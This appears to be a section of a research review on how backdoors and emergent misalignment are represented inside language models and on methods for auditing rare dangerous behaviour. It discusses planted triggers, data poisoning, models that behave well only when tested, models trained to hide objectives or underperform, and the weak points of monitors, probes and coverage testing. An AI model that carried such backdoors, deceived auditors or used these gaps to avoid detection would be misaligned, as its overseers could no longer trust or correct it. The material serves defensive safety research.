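The most detailed studies of where backdoors sit in a network use Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads through which a trigger makes a model write in French or German, using models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They gave a model a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output on the real trigger, and measured how much likelier the right French or German word became. They then did the same without triggers to find the heads that respond to the language of the preceding text. For each trigger,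 between three and six of the top ten heads were also among the top ten for ordinary language, whereas ten heads chosen at random would rarely include even one.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in three stages:

1. Attention heads in early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens at its last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%.
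2. The signal passes through the middle layers in a form that probes for French don't recognise. They classify the text as English, although disrupting the signal there stops the switch.
3. The last feedforward layer turns the signal into a preference for French words, and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

Recognising the trigger is a rare function, since scrambling its nine tokens stops the backdoor from working, while producing French is a common one. This backdoor therefore looks like a narrow detector connected to components that the model uses all the time. Even the detector is spread over many heads, and neither study establishes whether those heads do anything else on ordinary text.

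*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to separate these roles. In layer 15 of the same model, the attention output, the feedforward output and the representation passed between layers all contained features that fired on almost every triggered prompt and almost nothing else. But the features useful for controlling the behaviour were mostly in the representation passed between layers. Removing the selected features there cut the rate of French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Removing the selected attention features had no effect, although one attention feature detected the trigger perfectly. A part that is active only during a rare behaviour may therefore not cause it.

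In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of 27 layers also had features that detected both triggers well, while the 1-billion-parameter model had no such features. The larger model thus seems to have a partly general trigger detector.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers. Some of these learned features that could switch the model to French or German, but their reconstructions lost most of the backdoor. When those reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German trigger never worked.

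### How much has to be removed

Backdoors that researchers add by fine-tuning can look much more compact. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained masks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, counting every output of a weight matrix as a neuron. Deleting 0.42% of these neurons from Llama cut one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4% on a new set of prompts, while the model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. For the other backdoors, deleting 0.08–0.18% removed most of the effect, though one triggered by poetic style still worked 30% of the time on new text in Llama.

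A second mask picked out neurons that could produce the backdoor's response by themselves. These made up 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. Nearly all of them are also in the cleaned network, even though training penalised overlap. The shared neurons make up 1.70% of all neurons in Llama and 6.75% in Qwen. This suggests that the backdoor is not separate from normal abilities, although Yu and colleagues conclude that it is.

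If these percentages refer to the same neurons, the circuit that produces the backdoor contains almost none of the neurons whose deletion stops it. In that case, at least one mask has probably found something other than the original mechanism. As with the masks for power-seeking, the missing control is a test of the method where there is no mechanism to find.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used cruder pruning, which involves fewer choices that could themselves produce a result. It removed half of the attention heads or half of the feedforward layers from models with different backdoors, then compared the damage to the backdoor and to general knowledge. MMLU scores fell from about 58% to 44%, so the models lost roughly 40% of their margin over guessing.

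Backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests faded somewhat faster, from a success rate of about 21% to 10% or 7%. Backdoors that make its tone hostile fell from 46% to about 26%, roughly as fast as general knowledge. When the researchers removed 90% instead of half, hostile responses became more frequent than before pruning. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the backdoors that stop refusals are more localised than general ability, but the hostile-tone ones are not. The difference at half pruning is modest, but it shows that the result depends on what the backdoor does.

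A compact backdoor may also be a direction rather than a set of neurons. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, took the difference between a model's average activations with and without the trigger, and scaled it to a vector $b$ of length 1. The simplest version of their edit changes each output matrix $W$ in the middle and late layers to

$$W'=W-b\,b^\top W$$

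The layer can then no longer write along $b$. All its neurons remain, but each loses any part of its output in that direction. In one test on Gemma 3 4B, this cut the backdoor's success rate to 5.5%. It also raised the rate of harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests by 14 percentage points, because $b$ overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse them. The backdoor's response was an insult, which has no obvious connection with refusal.

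Kim and colleagues reduced the side effect to about 6 points by protecting four refusal directions. Their full method lowered the average success rate of six backdoors in Gemma from 99.5% to 1.7%, with little loss of ability. A backdoor can therefore be easy to remove even if every neuron it uses also serves other functions.

A backdoor's location may not be stable. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that disabling a single attention head in a critical layer reduced backdoor success by 38–60%. After the researchers added new backdoors to the same model, the critical layer moved from layer 18 to layer 4. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) found that backdoor features in speech models were difficult to isolate in representations that serve several tasks.

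### Why diluted poison can work better

Training data unrelated to a trigger-dependent behaviour can affect whether a model learns it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German.

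Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name always occur together, so training can attribute the trait to either, and attributing it to the task requires less change. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears when the model sees the name is

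$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

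The experiments don't measure where the model stores the German response, so they are not evidence of a separate subnetwork, but they are relevant to how conditional use arises. Training favours a shared pathway over separate ones if the shared pathway can fit the data. A shared pathway can't fit the clean lists, so the model has to learn a narrower one. A behaviour can therefore become tied to a rare cue because the rest of the training data is ordinary.

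### Emergent misalignment

Some misbehaviour appears without anyone planting a trigger. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced emergent misalignment to features that represent misaligned characters, especially one for a "toxic persona". Strengthening these features made a model misbehave, and weakening them made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could also reverse the misalignment.

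In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

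This fits a common mechanism put to a new use much better than it fits a rare specialist. A model needs to represent villains to predict fiction, so the features exist and have an ordinary use before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to make them influence answers they previously had little effect on. Similarly, in the earlier example, changing one weight let the network output an answer it was already computing.

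*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this reading. It also cites findings that separately misaligned models develop nearly the same direction in their activations, and that training on different narrow tasks changes overlapping parts of weight space. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that a similar direction doesn't prove that the same components produce it.

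The best evidence about particular weights comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). The researchers found a sparse set of weights linked to misbehaviour in one domain and deleted them before fine-tuning the model on bad examples. This made broad misalignment less frequent, often even when the examples came from another domain, and the model kept most of its general ability. In the experiments of Adewuyi and colleagues, almost any 1% of the weights was enough to learn a new task, but the weights behind broad misalignment seem harder to replace. They are specialised and form at least a loose group, though they contribute to many kinds of misbehaviour.

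Other results suggest that when one mechanism is blocked, training can produce the same behaviour through another. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discouraged the use of misalignment features in layer 20, but misalignment returned with longer training. Restoring the original model's activations reduced it most when done in layers before layer 20.

The common mechanism may not cover every case. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studied models that became misaligned after training on acceptable data, and found a different direction for each domain rather than a single "evilness" vector.

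Broad misalignment can also depend on the prompt. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tests, each with a prompt containing an instruction to cheat. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When four-fifths of the training examples were instead honest answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the cheating prompt and stayed near 4.5% under the normal one. Such a model may be using the same persona features only when the prompt activates them, although its behaviour makes it look as if it contains a rare specialist.

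### Planted behaviour and behaviour that arises by itself

Planted backdoors are probably easier to locate than behaviour that nobody intended. They usually pair one clear trigger with one fixed response, which researchers repeat many times during training. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a tenth of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. This training encourages a sharp internal distinction between triggered and ordinary inputs. Anthropic's researchers warn that the signal their probes detected may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoors, and that they don't know whether naturally deceptive models would have such a signal. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

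Gaperon is a better test case for rare behaviour in one respect, because its triggers were part of pretraining and appeared in only about 0.02% of examples in a sample that matched its training mixture. But the triggers make it respond in ordinary French or German, which it also has to produce without them. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way. A response that the model doesn't otherwise need to produce might require more circuits of its own.

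Emergent misalignment is closer to behaviour that arises by itself, since researchers choose the narrow training data but not the broad result. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that it also occurs in reinforcement learning. Researchers notice it because it is broad. Unintended behaviour confined to one input in a million would be much harder to find, so the known cases are biased towards common mechanisms. Planted cases have the opposite bias because their designers make them narrow. Neither kind of case shows how often ordinary training creates a rarely triggered harmful behaviour with its own neurons.

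## What each answer means for finding rare dangerous behaviour

Suppose a model does something dangerous on a fraction $p$ of queries. If a tester runs $n$ independent queries, the probability of never seeing the behaviour is $(1-p)^n$. Seeing it at least once with 95% confidence therefore takes

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

queries, or about 3 million if $p$ is one in a million. The same formula limits what a clean result proves. If a million queries produce nothing dangerous, the tester can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about three in a million. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, three in a million would mean 3,000 dangerous responses daily.

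This assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will later receive. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that attackers can make rare inputs common, and that a deceptive model might behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

Some rare behaviour can occur without a rare input. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The model performs the same computation for two answers until they diverge, so this kind of rarity can come from the random choice of tokens, without any rarely used part of the network. The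 network's structure matters more when a behaviour depends on a rare input.

### What the structure would allow

If a dangerous behaviour has *separate parts*, it relies on neurons or weight components that hardly any other input uses. If it is a *rare combination*, every part has ordinary uses, and the behaviour appears only when particular parts are active together. If the computation is *entangled*, no way of dividing it into parts makes it simpler to describe. One network could contain all three. The table shows what four methods could achieve in each case.

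| Method | Separate parts | Rare combination | Entangled computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing until every part has been active | Shows which parts still need a test | Can finish before the behaviour appears | Has no meaningful parts to count |
| Inspecting or removing unused parts | Could reveal or delete the behaviour | Finds no unused part | Finds no unused part |
| Monitoring for unusual activity | Could detect a silent part becoming active | Must tell harmful new combinations from harmless ones | Needs a known sign of the behaviour |
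| Estimating rare outputs from activations | Fails if the part was silent in the sample | Could work if the parts occur together in a predictable way | Possible in principle, since it needs no parts |

### Running tests until every neuron has fired

Software engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage. For a set of test inputs $T$ and a threshold $t$, it is

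$$\frac{\text{number of neurons with activation above } t \text{ on at least one input in } T}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

In most of the systems examined in the DeepXplore paper, a single random input ran all of the program's code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The DeepXplore tool starts from an ordinary input and changes it step by step, using gradients, to activate new neurons and make several similar models disagree. A disagreement means that at least one model is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the right answer. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 models. One driving system steered correctly on an image but turned towards the guardrail on a slightly darker version.

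Measuring coverage lets a tester see which parts of the network have not yet been active and search for inputs that activate them. The list of inactive parts may be very long, since in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model more than 70% of neurons never fired on 20 million tokens. Some of those neurons may be unable to fire on any input, so no search could activate them. Coverage also doesn't shorten the wait for a rare part to become active by chance. A part that matters on one query in a million still takes about 3 million random queries to appear.

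Later studies cast doubt on neuron coverage as a guide to testing:

- *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors credited to high coverage more likely came from the deliberate search for inputs that fool the model.
- Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a reward for coverage to such a search and found that it made the search less effective.
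- Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, found that gradient-based searches for errors did better than coverage-driven ones. Retraining image classifiers on tests that increased coverage also made them no more robust than retraining on tests that didn't.

The results for language models are similar. Ren, Song and colleagues tested several coverage measures on transformers in *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026). Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than noisy inputs did, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide the search produced 3–5% more inputs that fooled the model. Coverage was better at measuring how varied a set of tests was.

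These studies mostly looked for small changes to ordinary inputs that make a model fail. These failures can occur without involving a rarely used part of the network, so the results are weak evidence about whether coverage testing would find a separate part that produces a dangerous behaviour. The results do show that high coverage alone doesn't mean the testing was thorough.

### Why full coverage can miss a rare combination

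An example from Pei, Cao and colleagues also exposes a weakness of their measure, neuron coverage. Suppose an image classifier has a neuron for noses and another for the colour red, and mistakes a face for a car when both are strongly active. A clown's red nose would trigger the error, but few test images contain one. An ordinary face would activate the nose neuron and a red car would activate the red neuron, so testing on those two images would give complete neuron coverage without triggering the error.

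The free layer of 1,000 neurons, in which any 50 can be active on an input, shows how large this gap can be. The next table gives the number of random inputs needed for a 95% chance that every set of neurons of a given size has been active together at least once.

| Neurons in the set | Possible sets | Chance that one set is active on an input | Inputs needed to cover all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
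| 1 | 1,000 | 5% | about 190 |
| 2 | 499,500 | 0.25% | about 6,600 |
| 3 | 166 million | 0.012% | about 190,000 |
| 5 | 8 trillion | 0.000026% | about 130 million |

If a dangerous behaviour requires five particular neurons to be active together, it appears on about one input in 4 million. After about 190 inputs, a tester has seen every neuron active at least once, but has only about a one in 20,000 chance of having seen the behaviour.

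Researchers have proposed measures that count combinations. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes DeepCT, which borrows from the software practice of testing combinations of settings. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes others that count pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. These would catch the red nose only if the relevant neurons formed one of the counted pairs. Yang, Shi and colleagues describe a broader measure, which counts the distinct patterns formed by the most active neurons in every layer. In the free layer, nearly every input would produce a new pattern, so the count would be close to the number of tests.

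Neural Coverage (NLC), a newer measure, uses the covariances between neurons in a layer instead of counting sets. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that its score can depend on the order of the tests and that adding tests can lower it. A tester therefore can't use the score to decide when every combination has been active.

### Removing parts that seem unused

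If a dangerous behaviour runs on its own parts of the network, deleting every part that is inactive on ordinary text could remove the behaviour before anyone has observed it. In the 2018 fine-pruning experiments, pruning inactive neurons eliminated a backdoor from the face recogniser. The conditions suited pruning, however, because the network only had to recognise a fixed set of faces, and ordinary test images covered that task well.

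Many of a language model's rarely used skills are harmless. In the quantization model of neural scaling, how often skills are needed follows a power law. If that law continues indefinitely, skills that are each needed for less than one prediction in a million together account for about 40% of all predictions. If every skill had its own part of the network, most of those parts would be inactive on a million-token sample. Deleting them would remove a lot of harmless knowledge along with any dangerous behaviour.

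Inspecting the silent parts avoids this damage, but it requires a way to tell what they do without examples of their use. A tester could switch them on artificially and look at the output. This might reveal a part that directly produces dangerous text, but it would reveal less about a part that only detects a trigger, because that part's effect may depend on other activity that is also absent. Reading the weights alone can mislead, because interference creates strong links that hardly affect real computations.

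None of this helps when the behaviour comes from a rare combination of commonly used components. The Gaperon triggers, for example, work partly through attention heads that the models also use for ordinary French and German. Removing those heads would also damage normal language use, and inspecting them on ordinary text would show only their normal function.

### What a decomposition cannot learn from its data

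Methods that split a network into parts usually learn the parts from a sample of text, so they can miss behaviour that the text never triggers. A small example shows how this happens in parameter decomposition. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

and every input in the sample is a multiple of $(1,0)$. The piece with the 2 reproduces every output in the sample. The matrix with the 5 could stay in the leftover term, and ablating it would never change a result. But on the input $(0,1)$, the layer relies on it completely.

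VPD discourages large leftover weights, so training might move the 5 into a piece of its own. But the selector would still have no example on which that piece is important, so it could give the piece zero importance everywhere, including on the rare input that depends on it.

A rare piece can also be left out of the count after training. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use only if its average importance is above $10^{-6}$. A piece with an importance of 1 at one position in ten million and 0 everywhere else averages only $10^{-7}$. The decomposition had 28,940 pieces below the threshold. Most may be spare capacity, but the threshold can't distinguish that from a very rare function.

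Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that decomposing a model on a chosen subset of text would take less compute, though it wouldn't recover every piece. An auditor could choose that subset to include dangerous subjects, malicious prompts and likely triggers. The decomposition would then be less likely to miss dangerous behaviours, but only those someone had thought of. Another obstacle is that Cao and colleagues found VPD's decompositions of larger models uninterpretable.

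Sparse autoencoders have similar limits. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that they represent rare concepts poorly, and proposes training specialised ones on particular subjects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together in the data, a method that only learns to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. More text of the same kind would not solve this. For example, if every message from a bank's staff in an auditor's sample also mentions the bank's name, the autoencoder might learn one feature for both, even if a dangerous behaviour depends only on the name.

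In the Gaperon experiments, autoencoders trained on data without the triggers failed to reproduce most of each backdoor's effect, so a researcher who studied only their reconstructions would have thought the model much safer than it was.

### Monitoring for unusual activity

An auditor who can't find a behaviour in advance could try to detect it when it happens. If the network has separate parts, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever a previously inactive part becomes active. If a part was inactive on $n$ independent ordinary tokens, it should cause a false alarm on fewer than about $3/n$ of later ones. But false alarms add up over many parts. If 1,000 such parts each become active on one ordinary token in ten million, at different times, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every 10,000 tokens, or once in every ten conversations of 1,000 tokens.

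Monitoring for new combinations is harder. An input to the free layer activates enough neurons to form about 2.1 million sets of five. Even after a million earlier inputs, more than three-quarters of these sets would be new. The monitor would therefore flag every ordinary input unless it also had a way to distinguish the dangerous combinations.

Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents suggest that monitoring can work even if a network has no specialist subnetworks, because the probes detect a direction in the activations, and many neurons may contribute to it. However, a probe with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 99% of dangerous queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If one query in a million is dangerous, a billion queries would produce 990 correct alarms and about a million false ones. A second check that uses more compute could sort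 through the flagged queries, but only if it can recognise the behaviour.

### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Wu and Hilton tested whether a model's internals can be used to estimate how often it will produce an output too rare to observe by sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight simple distributions of random text, such as English words or fragments of Python. For each distribution and model, they picked 256 tokens, each ranked first by the model on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They measured these rates with about 4.3 billion samples. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, which is usually too few to see a given token even once.

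The methods that worked best search for inputs that produce the target token. They draw inputs from a new distribution $Q$ that favours the target, and then correct for having done so. If the original probability of an input $x$ is $P(x)$, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}\,h(x_j)$$

where $h(x_j)$ is 1 if the model produces the target and 0 otherwise. If the new distribution makes an input 10,000 times as common, a success on that input counts as only 1/10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, can work whatever the structure of the network, but only if the search finds inputs that cause the behaviour.

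Another method needs no such inputs. It splits each of the model's final activations into two uncorrelated components, one along a direction that favours the target token. It then pairs every first component with every second one, as if the two were independent, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The method beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling.

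Recombination works well for behaviours that are rare combinations of common parts. Suppose a behaviour needs two independent conditions that each hold on one input in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs contains about ten examples of each condition, but probably none of the behaviour. Multiplying the two rates still gives the correct rate of one in a million. If the behaviour instead depends on a separate part that was inactive on all 10,000 inputs, the sample contains no trace of that part's effect, so the method has nothing to extrapolate from.

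Real conditions are seldom independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that uncorrelated components can still depend on each other, and find that recombination tends to overestimate the rarest outputs. Their own method approaches the rare output in stages. It gives each activation a score $s$ for how close it comes to producing the target, keeps the highest-scoring ones, creates variations of them, and repeats this with a higher threshold. The estimate multiplies the shares that pass each threshold $L_k$:

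$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

For example, if one activation in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. The staged method was less biased than recombination, and more accurate overall in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. The staged method relies on a simplified distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so it would still miss a part of the network that was inactive in the sample.

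Wu and Hilton still want methods that avoid searching for inputs, because a search can fail even when the output's probability can be estimated without one. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input (a 256-bit code designed to be impossible to reverse), nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, $2^{-256}$. A backdoor with a secret password could make a search fail in the same way. Their experiments are far from such cases, covering only single-token outputs, text made of independent random tokens, and very small models.

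Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of harmful answers to a given request in models with up to 14 billion parameters. They shifted a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then used importance sampling to calculate how often the original model would give them. This method needed 10–20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. It requires a direction in the activations that makes the behaviour more common, but not a separate subnetwork. They also found that harmless changes to a request's wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

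### Forecasting from smaller tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to predict how likely the riskiest query in a much larger set would be to produce an unwanted behaviour. They measured the probability of that behaviour for each test query. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that this probability reaches or exceeds for only one query in $n$. They found that, for the riskiest queries, $-\ln Q(n)$ falls roughly as a power of $n$, so it shrinks by about the same factor every time $n$ grows tenfold.

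Suppose the probability $Q$ of the behaviour is one in a million for the riskiest 1% of queries and one in 100,000 for the riskiest 0.1%. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 0.83. Multiplying by that factor for each of two more tenfold steps gives 8.0, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about once in 3,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

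Forecasts based on 900 test queries predicted the highest risk among 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The larger query sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test sets, and their queries came from the same source.

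These forecasts require risk to increase smoothly from ordinary queries to the most dangerous ones. This is plausible when queries activate the same common parts to different degrees. It fails when a part stays inactive until a query contains an exact password, because queries without the password show no trend from which to predict the behaviour. Successful forecasts for one behaviour are therefore no evidence that the network lacks a different behaviour with such a specific trigger.

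### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Researchers can test auditing methods on models whose hidden behaviours are already known. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

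The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. The most useful tools had a second model write many varied prompts and collect the responses. Prompts that asked the audited model to continue raw text raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examine or change activations, including sparse autoencoders, did less well. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on models trained more strongly against confessing, partly because misleading results distracted the agent.

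One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, and none of the tools that use activations helped. When the agent could make the model write users' messages as well as its own, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. This method works whether or not separate parts of the network produce the behaviour, as long as the model tends to reproduce the trigger.

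Activations may still contain useful signs of hidden behaviour, despite the poor results for activation tools. Several of the tools, including the sparse autoencoders, used activations from only 50 general prompts. A part of the network that activates only for an Anthropic researcher would probably have been inactive on all of them.

Sheshadri and colleagues also cite two earlier exercises with human auditors. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In the other, auditors who could only exchange text with models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. None of these audits tested for one-in-a-million behaviour. Many of the *AuditBench* behaviours appear in ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training may leave traces that make their models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arises less directly.

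### Auditing while the structure is unknown

It makes sense to start with methods that don't depend on how the network is organised, such as searching for inputs that cause harm, especially with prompts that the model itself helps to generate. An auditor can combine this search with a large random test and report the limit of $3/n$ for the kind of queries tested. Prompts from the search can't count towards $n$, because they are not a random sample of what users will ask.

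Lists of silent parts are still useful as leads. An auditor can search for inputs that activate them, switch them on artificially, and check whether removing them changes anything on difficult prompts. Finding a dangerous part would be valuable, but finding none is weak evidence that rare combinations of parts are safe. A decomposition that looks harmless is weak evidence too, so the auditor should also examine the leftover weights and the pieces that fall below the threshold for use.

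Planting known behaviours in copies of the model would help measure how much an audit misses. The planted set should include triggers that are hard to guess and responses that rely on ordinary abilities, because behaviours with their own neurons may be easier to find. If the auditors find all 20 of 20 planted behaviours, they can be 95% confident of missing fewer than about 14% of similar ones. That figure doesn't apply to behaviour that arises by itself, which may leave fewer traces.

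Even a good audit can miss something, so developers also need safeguards after release. They can start with a small group of users, check the model's outputs as well as its activations, and update their forecasts as real queries arrive. Jones and colleagues suggest this continuous forecasting because it depends less on the original test queries staying typical. If developers can name a dangerous capability before training, they can also train a removable expert for it, which they can leave out without first having to find it.
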